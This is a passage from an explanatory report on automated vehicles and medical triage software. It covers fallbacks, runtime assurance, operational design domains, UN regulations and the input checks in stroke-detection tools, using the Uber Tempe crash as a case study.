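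The software didn't place her in the car's path and register an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had programmed the car to suppress braking for the first second of an emergency, so that the system could check the hazard and calculate another path, or the human operator could take over. They worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve hard for no reason. The operator got no alert when the second began.

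The one-second delay ended 0.2 seconds before impact. The car then sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, because the engineers allowed hard braking only if it would prevent the collision altogether. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

The fallback was the operator, who had looked down towards her phone for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. On this view, a fallback must not rely on a distracted person noticing the danger within a second, without an alert.

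The one-second suppression of braking was only part of the failure. A rough calculation from NTSB's figures suggests that braking as soon as the system detected the emergency would have reduced the impact speed only to 30–35 mph, because Uber also limited how quickly the braking force could build up. With the looser limit Uber adopted after the crash, the speed would have been a little over 20 mph. The car lost more time in the preceding four seconds, when its software kept reclassifying the object and had no cautious default for one it could not identify.

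Volvo had built the car with its own emergency braking, but Uber's system disabled this while driving the car. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system would have avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. It would have started braking 1.4 seconds before the original impact, only slightly before Uber's software detected the emergency, but slowing the car gave her time to walk clear. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the real results might have been worse.

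Uber later removed the pause in stages and let the car brake hard even when braking could only soften a crash. The company reported no rise in false alarms, though by then it had lowered its maximum test speed from 45 mph to 25 mph. The NTSB accepted that a brief pause may be reasonable in an experimental system that makes errors. It criticized Uber for combining the pause with a rule against braking to soften a crash, and for removing Volvo's system without fully replacing it.

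### Fail-safe and fail-operational design

A fail-safe system goes into a harmless state when something breaks, often by switching itself off. Triage software can work this way where nurses can take over. A fail-operational system keeps working after a fault, at least until it reaches a safe state.

A driverless car on a freeway has to be fail-operational. Braking gently to a stop from 65 mph (29 m/s), at 3 m/s², takes nearly ten seconds and 140 metres. Some system has to keep the car in its lane and watch the traffic until it stops, even if the main computer has failed.

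Installing a second computer with the same software can give little protection, because both copies make the same mistakes. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical engineering, cites a review of digital controls in the nuclear industry whose main concern was faults shared by every identical copy. Learned components are particularly prone to this, according to *Synergistic Simplex* (2026). Liu and colleagues' fifty networks, for example, all made the same errors on the X-rays. *Synergistic Simplex* favours backups that use different algorithms or sensors.

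When an automated car cannot continue normally, it has three main fallbacks:

1. **Slow down.** This needs only working brakes and a view of the traffic, and it gives the system more time.
2. **Pull over.** The car also needs steering, an accurate position, sensors that cover the side and rear, and a free shoulder.
3. **Stop in the lane.** The car needs brakes and enough steering to stay between the lines, but it ends up standing in traffic.

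Pulling over usually leaves the car in a better place than stopping in the lane, but it requires more working equipment and more time. The car therefore has to start slowing before it is clear whether it can reach the shoulder. If the sensors on the shoulder side then fail, the car can still stop in its lane. Stopping in the lane is a last resort because a stopped robotaxi can block an ambulance, and remote assistance may come too late to prevent that.

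Uber's engineers gave their test car a fallback action for failures it could predict, and relied entirely on the operator for the rest. When the car was about to leave its mapped area, it alerted the operator early. If she did not respond, it sounded a second alert and gradually slowed down. After a sudden fault, it only sounded an alert.

### Runtime assurance

Engineers cannot prove that a large neural network will always choose a safe action. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes complete verification of realistic systems with learned parts as not yet feasible. Runtime assurance avoids the problem by verifying a much simpler controller and keeping it ready to take over.

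The standard design is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* credits to Sha in 2001. Engineers have since used runtime assurance in flight control and spacecraft. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody trusts fully, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. In a car, a simple version might work like this:

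1. The complex controller proposes the next action.
2. The monitor checks whether the safe controller could still stop the car in time after that action.
3. If it could, the car carries out the action. If not, the safe controller takes over.

The car in the earlier example travels at 15 m/s, and its monitor checks the gap to any obstacle every 0.1 seconds. The safe controller needs 18.75 metres to stop, and the car covers 1.5 metres between checks, so the monitor must switch to the safe controller once the gap falls below 20.25 metres. With an obstacle 30 metres ahead, the complex controller has 0.65 seconds to produce a decision. Engineers can therefore define "in time" exactly and test it before the car goes on the road.

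However, a cautious monitor interrupts too often. If engineers can guarantee braking of only 4 m/s², perhaps because the road may be wet, the stopping distance rises to 28.1 metres. The monitor then has to take over at 29.6 metres, almost as soon as the obstacle comes within 30 metres.

A safe controller's region of attraction is the set of states from which it is sure to recover, and this region limits how freely the complex controller can operate. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for mobile robots that calculates the region for current conditions and chooses among several safe controllers. The design stayed safe when the researchers deliberately introduced faults. The paper also discusses safety filters, which adjust each command instead of switching controllers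 but can cause chattering, a rapid switching between corrections.

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites methods that check even earlier, before a car begins a manoeuvre, whether a fallback will remain possible. A car using such a method would start to overtake only if it could also abandon the attempt safely.

None of this helps if the monitor does not detect the danger. In Tempe, a perfectly verified brake controller that used Uber's perception software would have had no reason to act until 1.2 seconds before impact. *Synergistic Simplex* therefore applies the same idea to perception. Volvo's emergency braking could have provided an independent check. Uber and Volvo had considered it incompatible with Uber's system because the two radars might interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands, but they solved both problems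 after the crash.

### Postponing a decision

Two papers from October 2026 tested systems that may put off a decision only for a limited time.

*Efficient Hybrid Hard-Soft Signal Temporal Logic MPC for Driving under Multimodal Uncertainty* (Manas and Paschke, 2026) describes a planner that normally calculates a new path every 0.1 seconds. The planner considers several possible actions by each nearby vehicle, such as yielding or driving on. It can postpone the full calculation for one step if, for example, a nearby vehicle's two most likely actions have similar probabilities.

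Before the planner can postpone its full calculation, a safety shield tests a fixed list of steering and acceleration commands by projecting each up to 1.5 seconds ahead. It permits the delay only if at least one command keeps the car far enough from everything in all the predicted behaviours. The car then carries out that command for 0.1 seconds. If the shield finds no such command, the planner has to do the full calculation. If that fails, the planner tries again without the goals for comfort and extra clearance but keeps the safety limits. If that fails too, it uses an emergency command, so the car always has an instruction.

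The planner completed 298 of 300 simulated drives with no collisions or rule violations. It postponed on 10.5 per cent of steps overall, and on up to 22 per cent in one of the intersection scenarios. These results are encouraging, but they can't be used to measure how much postponement contributed, because none of the rival planners was the same design with only postponement removed. Manas and Paschke give no formal guarantee for the postponed steps. The planner was also sometimes late. One calculation in twenty took more than 0.36 seconds, and a car at 15 m/s covers over five metres in that time.

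*From Trust Scores to Driver Decisions* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut, 2026) simulates vehicles that warn one another about hazards, some of them dishonestly. A vehicle that receives reports must decide whether the hazard is real and whether to change its route. It weights each report by the sender's record, the sender's distance from the hazard, and the report's age. If the combined evidence is too weak, the vehicle waits and checks again every second until it is close enough to observe the hazard itself.

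Abasıkeleş-Turgut took three rules for vehicles still unsure at that point and compared them with a system that always decided as soon as it had a report.

| Rule | Hazards missed per 1,000 encounters | Unnecessary detours per 1,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Decide at once | 100.1 | 94.8 |
| Wait, then keep to the route | 136.9 | 65.9 |
| Wait, then follow the best guess | 96.1 | 81.0 |
| Wait, then take a detour | 84.5 | 123.2 |

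Abstaining and then doing nothing missed far more hazards than deciding at once. Waiting and then following the best guess was better on both counts, and it remained better in all 43 combinations of attack type and share of dishonest vehicles. The benefit came from the extra evidence that arrived during the wait, combined with a rule for ending the wait.

The gain was modest, at about four fewer missed hazards and fourteen fewer detours per 1,000 encounters. The simulation also assumed perfect radio reception. Its vehicles decided at least 250 metres from the hazard, which gave them far more room than a car has 30 metres from a pedestrian.

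### When acting is the mistake

Supporters of abstention can reply that a forced guess can itself cause harm. A car that brakes hard for a plastic bag may be hit from behind. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars were in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle rear-ended the test car. This does not prove that the braking was unnecessary, but it gave Uber some reason to worry about sudden stops. In the hazard simulation, deciding at once also sent more drivers on unnecessary detours than waiting and then guessing did.

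This reply is convincing against a rule that forces every component to guess, but much weaker against one that requires a fallback, because a car can brake lightly without first identifying the object. Even light braking may carry some risk when a lorry is behind the car, so engineers have to test the fallback as carefully as the main action.

A better reply is to make waiting safer before the system is in doubt. In the driving example, a car travelling at 13.9 m/s (50 km/h) instead of 15 m/s can wait a full second and still stop within 30 metres. The lower speed adds about five seconds to each kilometre. A hospital can make waiting safer by adding staff. With two reviewers instead of one, the last of the 20 deferred patients waits 36 minutes instead of 76, and review is again the best choice for some of them.

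Precautionary safety applies this idea to setting speeds. Engineers first decide how often a given kind of accident may happen, then limit the car's speed so that its braking can keep accidents within that rate. In an example from *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022), accidents of a certain severity must be at least 1,000,000 hours apart on average. Based on simulated braking and the expected number of incidents, the average was only 200,000 hours at 60 km/h on urban roads with a 70 km/h limit, so the car had to drive more slowly there.

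*A Framework for Precautionary Safety for Automated Driving Systems* (Gyllenhammar, de Campos and colleagues, 2026) extends the method so that the limits change with the car's abilities and surroundings. Its case study combines a jaywalking pedestrian with a vehicle following behind the car, so braking too late endangers the pedestrian and braking too hard endangers the people in both vehicles.

Slower automated cars can disrupt traffic and lose the acceptance of other road users, according to *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (2023), which deals with pedestrians hidden from the car's sensors. The paper also notes that there is no general agreement on how much risk from automated driving is acceptable. It therefore recommends that designers state openly what they assume about hidden pedestrians when they set a speed. If they assume that nobody will step out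 from behind a parked van, the car can go faster, but it will have less time to react if somebody does.

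## The case for fixing limits in advance: operating domains for automated vehicles

According to the third view, most decisions about when to hold back should be made in advance. An engineer makes such a safety decision by setting a car's speed on the assumption that nobody will step out from behind a parked van, months before the car reaches the van. Before deployment, engineers choose the roads, speeds and weather in which the car may drive, test it in them, and write down what it must do when any of these conditions no longer holds. On the road, the car only has to check its surroundings against these conditions.

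The best reason to fix limits in advance is that a model's confidence is least reliable when the car most depends on it. Rain can spoil a camera image without making the network that processes it any less confident. A rain gauge's reading doesn't depend on the network, so a limit on rain rate still works when the network is confident but wrong.

Engineers also know what to test when the limits are fixed. If a car never exceeds 50 km/h, they can test it up to that speed and somewhat beyond, and state what the tests cover. With a confidence threshold, the situations in which the car abstains change every time engineers retrain the network, and nobody can list them beforehand.

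Engineers also have far more time than the car. They can discover months ahead that a road has no shoulder for two kilometres and leave it off the map. A car that first detects the missing shoulder in an emergency at 65 miles an hour has a few seconds to choose where to stop.

Outsiders can check a written limit. Under the European Commission's 2019 guidelines, the manufacturer should declare the roads, area, weather and speed range for its automated mode. The system must recognise whether it is inside that domain, operate only there, and handle any situation it meets there. DGITM (2022), a French transport ministry document, quotes similar wording from a United Nations rule, which ties the absence of unreasonable risk to the manufacturer's declared boundaries. A regulator can also object to one part of a declared domain, such as freeways, without having to judge the driving software.

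### How engineers write a domain

SAE J3016 defines the operational design domain but gives only examples of what belongs in it, such as geographical and time-of-day restrictions. Two later documents, PAS 1883 (a British specification that BSI published in 2020) and ISO 34503 (an international standard from 2023), give a fuller list of attributes under three headings. Scenery covers the road and what stands on or beside it, including junctions, tunnels, lane markings and roadworks. Environmental conditions cover weather, light, smoke or dust, and radio connectivity. Dynamic elements are the surrounding traffic and the car's own movement.

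Whoever defines the operating domain states which values of each attribute it permits and which it excludes. The U.S. Department of Transportation notes in its framework for testing automated vehicles that the boundaries of conditions such as rain are difficult to define and that droplet sizes vary greatly. A tester cannot use a limit such as "no heavy rain" until someone defines "heavy" with a number.

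In a study of automated parking, *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) follow an industry guide and classify rain as light below 2.5 mm an hour, moderate up to 7.7 mm and heavy above that. They grade fog by visibility, from 1,610 metres or more down to less than 60 metres. In a draft of the European rules, the European Commission (2021) asked manufacturers for limits of this kind on fog, rainfall, snow, wind, brightness, temperature and the depth of water a vehicle may drive through.

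Whoever defines the domain also has to decide how to treat conditions that the definition doesn't mention. If the domain permits them, a car may drive in hail because nobody thought to list it. Excluding them is safer in theory, but the car then has to stop in hail and will stop more often overall.

Limits can also depend on one another. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, distinguish the attributes and their ranges from the relations between attributes, such as how a car's tightest turn depends on its speed. They consider some of these relations, such as those involving weather, almost impossible to define beforehand. The number of combinations is also a problem, since seven attributes with three values each give 2,187. Even if the value of each attribute is safe on its own, the combination may not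 be.

Descriptions of operating domains still have no common legal format. The first version of the new UN rules does not address a taxonomy for describing domains, according to *ADS IWG*, GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the plans of the UN working group on automated driving.

### A short domain for a city robotaxi

The table gives a domain for an imaginary robotaxi. It uses the rain classes above, and the other figures are illustrative. The car starts the fallback as soon as it detects that a condition no longer holds.

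| Attribute | Permitted | Fallback when the condition fails | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road type | Mapped city streets, no freeways | Leave at the next junction or exit, then park | 2 minutes |
| Speed | Up to 50 km/h, or 40 km/h in moderate rain | Brake to the limit | 2 seconds |
| Rain rate | Below 7.7 mm an hour, averaged over a minute | Slow to 30 km/h and park at the next free kerb | 2 minutes |
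| Signal state | Working traffic lights that the car can read | Stop at the line and ask for remote assistance | Before the line |
| Roadworks | Works that leave a marked lane open | Stop before the first cone, then take another route | Before the first cone |
| Standing water | Up to 10 cm deep; unknown depth counts as deeper | Stop short of the water, then take another route | Before the water |

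A tester can check every row. For example, the car should keep driving in artificial rain of 7 mm an hour, but at 9 mm an hour it should be parked within two minutes of the average passing the limit.

The last three rows give the limit as a distance instead of a time, and that distance sets a requirement for the sensors. A car at 50 km/h covers 13.9 metres every second. If it takes one second to interpret what its sensors detect and then brakes gently at 3 m/s², it needs 13.9 + 13.9² ÷ 6, or about 46 metres, to stop. It must read a signal, find a cone or recognise water from at least that far away. Otherwise, it cannot keep to its domain at 50 km/h.

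At 30 km/h the car covers a kilometre in the two minutes allowed for rain, so every street in the domain must have somewhere to park within a kilometre. The car also drives outside its limit for those two minutes, so engineers have to test it in rain well above 7.7 mm an hour.

None of these rows specifies when the car may hold off starting a new manoeuvre because it is uncertain, so a second table is needed to cover that.

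| State of the car | May it decline to act? | What it must do otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| At the depot or kerb before a trip | Yes, for as long as necessary | |
| Parked legally during a trip | Yes, if the passenger can get out safely | |
| Waiting at a red light | Only until the light turns green | Move off, or ask for remote assistance |
| Moving along a city street | No | Slow down and park |
| In a tunnel | No | Drive out, unless something blocks the way |
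| On a level crossing | No | Clear the tracks |
| In a live freeway lane after a wrong turn | No | Keep moving with the traffic and take the next exit |

The car has to decide at the entrance whether to go into the tunnel or onto the level crossing, because once it has entered it may not refuse to continue. Suppose the crossing is 12 metres long and the car 5 metres. At 20 km/h the car needs about three seconds to get completely clear, and it needs room on the far side to do so. The domain should therefore permit the car to enter only when it can detect that room. A 600-metre tunnel takes 43 seconds at 50 km/h, which is too long for a car whose forward camera is already failing.

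The freeway row covers a situation that the operating domain prohibits. The rule "no freeways" alone doesn't specify what the car should do if a diversion puts it on one.

### Monitoring the limits on the road

A limit can protect people only if the car can measure the attribute it restricts. Wheel sensors measure speed well, and the car can identify the road type from its position on a map. It can measure rain with a sensor on the windscreen and estimate visibility from the distance at which it loses sight of known objects.

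No instrument measures roadworks or traffic signals, so the car has to use learned software to recognise a cone or a dark signal. Fixed limits were meant to replace the judgement of that kind of software. In the Waymo recalls, a written exclusion for closed lanes would not have helped when the software did not recognise the work zone. The argument for fixed limits is therefore much stronger for speed, weather and road type than for anything a camera has to interpret.

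Cars also get different amounts of notice before they leave their operating domain. CEDR, the association of Europe's national road authorities, classifies departures as planned or unplanned, and their locations as fixed or variable. The end of a mapped area is planned and fixed, so the car can prepare for it when it chooses its route. A departure caused by a hailstorm is unplanned, and its location is variable.

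To avoid crossing a limit before the fallback is complete, the car needs a margin. The minimum is:

margin = rate of change × time the fallback takes

If rain is increasing by 1 mm an hour every minute and parking takes two minutes, the car must start to park at 5.7 mm an hour to be off the road by the time the rain reaches the limit of 7.7 mm an hour. This margin reduces the need to test the car beyond the limit, but some testing is still needed because a cloudburst can pass both figures within seconds. Engineers also need to set a separate, lower limit for starting again. Otherwise, a car in rain that wavers around the limit would repeatedly park and set off.

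When a sensor degrades, the operating domain should shrink. Suppose dirt on a camera limits the robotaxi to reading traffic lights from 30 metres away. With the same one-second delay and gentle braking, the highest speed v from which it can stop within 30 metres satisfies v + v² ÷ 6 = 30. That gives 10.7 m/s, so the car should lower its limit from 50 to about 38 km/h until somebody cleans the lens. If a sensor on the kerb side fails completely, the car can no longer check that a space is free before pulling in. Every "park" entry in the first table depends on that check, so the car should finish the trip on streets where it can stop safely in its lane, or not start another one.

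### Hazards without a fault

Engineers still have to decide which limits matter. ISO 21448, published in its current form in 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns harm from a system in which nothing has broken. The underlying weakness, or "functional insufficiency", can lie in the specification, when engineers asked for the wrong behaviour, or in performance, when the system cannot do what they asked. A triggering condition, such as a low sun in front of the camera, turns the weakness into dangerous driving.

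Waymo's work-zone failures seem to include both performance insufficiencies and specification errors. Failing to recognise a work zone is a performance insufficiency. When the software recognised the work zone but gave priority to avoiding other hazards, it was probably following a faulty specification.

Once engineers know the triggering condition, they can improve the system or restrict its use. If low sun blinds the camera, they can fit a better one or keep the car off west-facing streets in the hour before sunset. Restricting use is usually faster, and the restriction then becomes part of the operating domain.

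ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. The aim is to shrink both hazardous groups, known and unknown. A domain limit can exclude only known hazardous scenarios, so engineers must first discover the unknown ones through analysis, testing or experience on the road.

### Deriving limits from hazards

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance's method, published in July 2025, derives the limits from the hazards and also connects them to the network's uncertainty. Their example is automated valet parking, in which a driver leaves the car at a drop-off point and it drives itself to a free space. The car must not collide with a pedestrian while the car is moving.

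1. Engineers break the driving task into abilities, such as detecting an obstacle, and list the conditions on which each ability depends.
2. They choose a hazard, such as a collision with a pedestrian hidden behind an object, and trace the events that could lead to it in a fault tree.
3. The conditions at the ends of the tree, such as fog, wet ground and speed, become the attributes of the domain. Each gets a numerical range.
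4. They turn the tree into a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities, and add two further items: the uncertainty of the object detector, and how well its training data cover the relevant scenes.
5. While the car drives, it enters the current rain, light and speed into the Bayesian network, which returns an updated confidence that the detector is working safely.

The car estimates the detector's uncertainty by running the same image through the detector several times, each time with different random parts of the detector switched off, and measuring how much the answers differ. Engineers call this Monte Carlo dropout.

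Suppose the answers barely differ, so the detector's uncertainty appears low. The Bayesian network might then put the chance of a correct detection at 98 per cent on a dry day, but at 85 per cent when the gauge measures heavy rain. A confidence threshold on the detector alone would miss this drop, because the detector's own output is the same in both cases.

The method is a sensible compromise between a fixed list and a model's own confidence, but there is little evidence yet that it works. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance built a proof-of-concept tool and do not report how well its scores predict missed pedestrians. Experts supply the initial probabilities, so if they underestimate a condition's effect, that condition will lower the confidence too little. The measure of data coverage is also crude, because it is only the share of training samples that show relevant scenes, and 2 samples out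 of 100 get the same score as 2,000 out of 100,000.

They also use decision trees to refine the limits from simulated drives, but two of the printed rules contradict each other, which shows why an engineer should check such rules. One rule puts every speed above 43.79 km/h outside the domain in certain light, fog and sun. Another puts speeds above 56.64 km/h inside it in the same conditions if no more than 18.4 mm of rain falls in an hour. A car at 60 km/h in drizzle in those conditions would therefore be both outside and inside its domain.

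### Deriving limits from data

Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, published a method in January 2026 that derives the domain from records of past operation. Each recorded state, such as a particular combination of speed and altitude, becomes an anchor point. Around each anchor the method places a bell-shaped curve that is 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance. The height of the curve at a new state x is its affinity α<sub>i</sub>(x) to that anchor. The method combines the affinities to all the anchors into one score:

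α(x) = 1 − (1 − α<sub>1</sub>(x)) × (1 − α<sub>2</sub>(x)) × … × (1 − α<sub>N</sub>(x))

If a new state has affinities of 0.6 and 0.5 to two anchors and almost none to the rest, its score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.8. The state counts as inside the domain if its score reaches a threshold. To set the threshold, engineers hold back some of the records and decide what share of valid states they will accept excluding by mistake, say 10 per cent. This method, called conformal calibration, assumes that future states resemble the held-back ones, as do the prediction sets described earlier.

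If engineers also have records of states that are definitely outside the domain, the method narrows the nearest curves until every such state has a very low score.

The team tested the method on data for aircraft collision avoidance, where they knew the true domain. With the threshold set for 10 per cent mistaken exclusions, more than 99 per cent of the test states it classified as inside the domain were inside. But it identified only 59 per cent of the states inside the vertical avoidance system's domain and 46 per cent of those inside the horizontal system's. It missed so many because the recorded flights did not cover large parts of the known domain. Wrongly excluding a state would be the safer kind of error for a robotaxi, but a car that excluded half the conditions it could handle would stop very often.

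A simpler approach is to draw the smallest shape without dents, called a convex hull, around all the recorded states, but this can enclose dangerous gaps in the data. If a fleet has driven fast on dry roads and slowly in heavy rain, the hull also includes fairly fast driving in fairly heavy rain, which nobody has tried. When researchers removed a region from the flight data as a test, the hull wrongly included 54.7 per cent of the states in that region. The new method included 4.2 per cent, and 0.55 per cent once it had examples from the removed region.

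The score falls gradually as the system moves away from familiar states, so engineers can set warning levels above the threshold. A car could slow down at the first warning level and look for a place to park at the second.

The most serious limitation is that the records show where a system has operated, not where it is safe. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that unsafe conditions in the records stay inside the derived domain. If a fleet had driven through twenty flooded streets without incident, the method would include flooded streets in the domain. The researchers have not tested the method on data that change between development and use, and they recommend it as a supplement to expert judgement.

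### The United Nations rules

Regulators have written limits on the operating domain into law. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, is the amended rule for automated lane keeping on motorways. The original took effect on 22 January 2021, and the United Nations lists 57 parties to it. The amendment raised the top speed from 60 to 130 km/h. The lane-keeping systems are level 3, so a person in the driver's seat has to take over on request.

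The regulation distinguishes between planned and unplanned events that bring the car to the limit of its operating domain. A planned event is known in advance, such as the motorway exit on the car's route. The system must prompt the driver to take over early enough that, if the driver does nothing, the car can still stop before it gets there. For events that can't be known in advance, such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings, the system must prompt the driver as soon as it detects them.

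The system keeps driving after the request. If the driver does not respond, it must wait at least ten seconds before beginning its minimum risk manoeuvre, unless it has a severe fault. UNECE also requires the car to switch off any film or other entertainment on its built-in screens as soon as it makes the request, to get the driver's attention.

At 130 km/h the car covers 361 metres in ten seconds. Braking to a stop at 4 m/s² takes another 163 metres, so the takeover request for a planned event has to come at least 524 metres ahead. At 60 km/h the figure is 201 metres. The car can easily meet either requirement when the event is on its map. But if it detects cones from 200 metres at 130 km/h, it will reach them in five and a half seconds, before the driver's ten seconds are over. The system then has to slow down or avoid the cones itself, so it needs some ability to drive outside its domain.

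A newer regulation covers automated driving systems in general, including cars without a driver. The UN vehicle-rules forum adopted it on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). In a formal notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties six months to object to the regulation, which will probably be No. 185. It will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. UN News (2026) had expected it to enter into force earlier, about a month after adoption.

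The manufacturer must show that its system drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains. It does so with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that must cover fallback strategies. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) reports that the rules rely more on this argument and on monitoring cars in service than on pass-or-fail tests. Experts were still amending the fallback requirements in the final weeks before the vote.

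Draft guidance on driving outside the domain is also changing. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposal to replace "violation" with "failure to meet the ODD conditions" and to refer to a feature of the system instead of the whole system. The second change matters because one car can have a city feature and a freeway feature with different limits. A car leaving the freeway would then move from one feature's domain into the other's without having to stop.

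The new approach suits driverless cars better than a ten-second rule written for a person in the driver's seat. However, two manufacturers can choose very different limits and each justify their own. Without a common taxonomy, an authority will find it hard to tell which of them has left something out.

National rules will also differ. The United States takes part through a parallel global technical regulation, and NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country must put the regulation through its own rule-making process and can decline to adopt it. China published a mandatory standard for level 3 and level 4 vehicles on 30 July 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it applies to new types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. The European Union has had approval rules for fully automated vehicles since the European Commission's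 *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), and a 2026 amendment added separate specifications for automated valet parking.

### What the authors did not think of

The main objection to fixed limits is that a domain includes only what its designers thought of. Excluding everything the list does not permit helps when they have forgotten a value, such as hail under weather, but not when they have forgotten a whole attribute. If nobody included the state of the traffic signals, a car in a power cut can meet every condition on the list and still arrive at a junction it cannot handle.

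Even a long negotiation among experts leaves gaps. In May 2026, the group preparing the new UN regulation considered a proposal to count animals as road users. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the draft already described animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists, but some experts asked whether the change would require cars to respond to insects. The group postponed the question to a meeting in July.

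Supporters of fixed limits reply that the list can grow. Cars in service record what happens to them, manufacturers report it, and engineers add the missing conditions. A large fleet encounters those conditions quickly. Suppose there are 100 kinds of dangerous situation, each of which occurs once in a million kilometres on average. A test programme of a million kilometres has a 37 per cent chance of missing any given kind, so engineers should expect about 37 to be missing from the list at launch. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 300 km a day will then meet one of the missing kinds about eleven times a day.

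So the gaps are found within days, but members of the public are in the cars and on the road when that happens. The reply is convincing if most of these encounters end harmlessly and the operator notices them. It is weaker if the operator reacts too slowly or too narrowly. Waymo seems to have done so after the April events, since seven more cars entered closed freeway lanes in May despite its restrictions.

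The alternative, excluding every doubtful condition from the start, would make moving cars leave their domain more often. If the same fleet met an excluded condition once every 50 km, its cars would have to carry out 6,000 fallbacks a day, each requiring a safe place to stop, another route or human help.

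## Intended use, exclusions and input checks in emergency medicine

The maker of medical software defines its limits by patient and scan, much as a car's operating domain is defined by road and speed. A label may restrict the software to adults, to certain makes of scanner, or to the first 24 hours after symptoms begin. A car is supposed to check its own limits with its sensors, but hospital staff have to check many of the software's limits themselves, because no scan shows exactly when a patient's symptoms began.

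### How a stroke alert handles a scan

In February 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed Viz.AI to market ContaCT, software that analyses brain scans for a blocked large artery and alerts a stroke specialist. Innolitics' *ContaCT*, a copy of the FDA's decision summary, lists the software's limits. The patient must be older than 22 and must have had a stroke assessment and a CT angiogram of the head and neck, a scan in which staff inject a dye to make the arteries visible.

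1. The hospital's network sends a copy of the scan to ContaCT's server.
2. The software excludes the scan if it is incomplete, of poor technical quality or otherwise unsuitable. It also checks that the dye is visible in the brain and that there is no metal, such as an aneurysm clip.
3. It traces the large arteries and measures how far the dye extends along them.
4. If that length is below a fixed threshold of 60 mm, it sends an alert and a preview of the scan to the specialist's phone.
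5. A radiologist reads the original scan as usual, whether or not there was an alert.

The second step is an input-quality gate, a check that can make the system abstain before it makes any prediction. The protocol for the company's own test lists the faults that matter. The company could exclude scans with missing slices, slices thicker than 0.625 mm, an incomplete skull, no visible dye because of bad timing, or slices in the wrong order, which can happen when a technician corrects a scan by hand.

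Like a rain gauge on a car, checks of this kind don't rely on a model's confidence. Software can count the slices in a scan, for example. But the checks don't test whether the patient fits the label, so a sharp scan of a 15-year-old would pass every check in that list. The FDA named use on the wrong patients or with incompatible scanners as a risk, and relied on testing and labelling to control it.

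ContaCT gives the specialist no result other than an alert, so an unreadable scan, a missed blockage and healthy arteries all look the same on the specialist's phone. The normal workflow continues in each case, which is why the FDA found no major risks.

Still, when the software abstains, the patient loses the chance of a faster alert to the specialist. In the company's test on 300 scans, ContaCT flagged 87.8 per cent of those with a blockage and wrongly flagged about 10 per cent of the rest. For 44 correctly flagged patients, the radiology report recorded when the radiologist told the specialist. The radiologist's notification took 58.7 minutes on average, against 7.3 minutes for the software's alert.

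A patient whose scan the software rejects therefore misses a head start of about 51 minutes, but is no worse off than in a hospital without the software. The summary cites an estimate by Meretoja and colleagues that each minute saved before treatment adds an average of 4.2 days of healthy life. If treatment started the full 51 minutes earlier, the average gain would be about seven months. The real figure is probably lower, because a specialist who hears sooner cannot always start treatment that much sooner.

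### What the absence of an alert means

Running triage software alongside normal care protects patients only if staff don't take the absence of an alert as evidence that nothing is wrong. In November 2023 the FDA cleared Brainomix 360 Triage Stroke, which analyses CT scans taken without dye for bleeding and blocked large arteries. Its label warns that it is not a "rule-out device" and that every patient should have angiography whatever the software finds.

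The test results explain the warning. The software found 77 of 112 blockages (68.75 per cent) and wrongly flagged about 10 per cent of the scans without one. If 100 of 1,000 scanned patients had a blockage, the software would give no blockage alert for about 837 patients, and 31 of them, or one in 27, would have a blocked artery. It found 62 per cent of blockages in patients aged 70 or over and 85 per cent in those under 50, though the younger group included only 13 blockages. Blockages are hard to detect without dye, and radiologists found only 48 per cent of them in a comparison study.

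The Brainomix label has many more limits, and they differ in how easily anyone can check them when a patient arrives.

| Limit on the label | Who can check it, and when |
|---|---|
| Siemens, GE or Philips scanner | The software, from the scan file |
| No blurring from movement, no coils or shunts | The software or a radiographer, after the scan |
| Symptoms began within the past 24 hours, or the patient was last known to be well then | Staff, if the patient or a witness knows |
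| No brain surgery in the past six weeks and no stroke in the past four | Staff, from records or relatives |
| No tumour or abscess | Often only the radiologist who reads the scan |

A stroke can leave a patient unable to speak. If that patient arrives alone and without records, nobody can check the third and fourth limits, but the software will still process the scan.

Some limits also reflect where the maker has evidence rather than where the software fails. Viz ICH, a bleeding detector in the records that Innolitics collects, is not to be used on scans from machines made by any company but General Electric, even if the scans are clear and the software would otherwise analyse them. The software might work well at a hospital with a different scanner, but the hospital would have no way to know.

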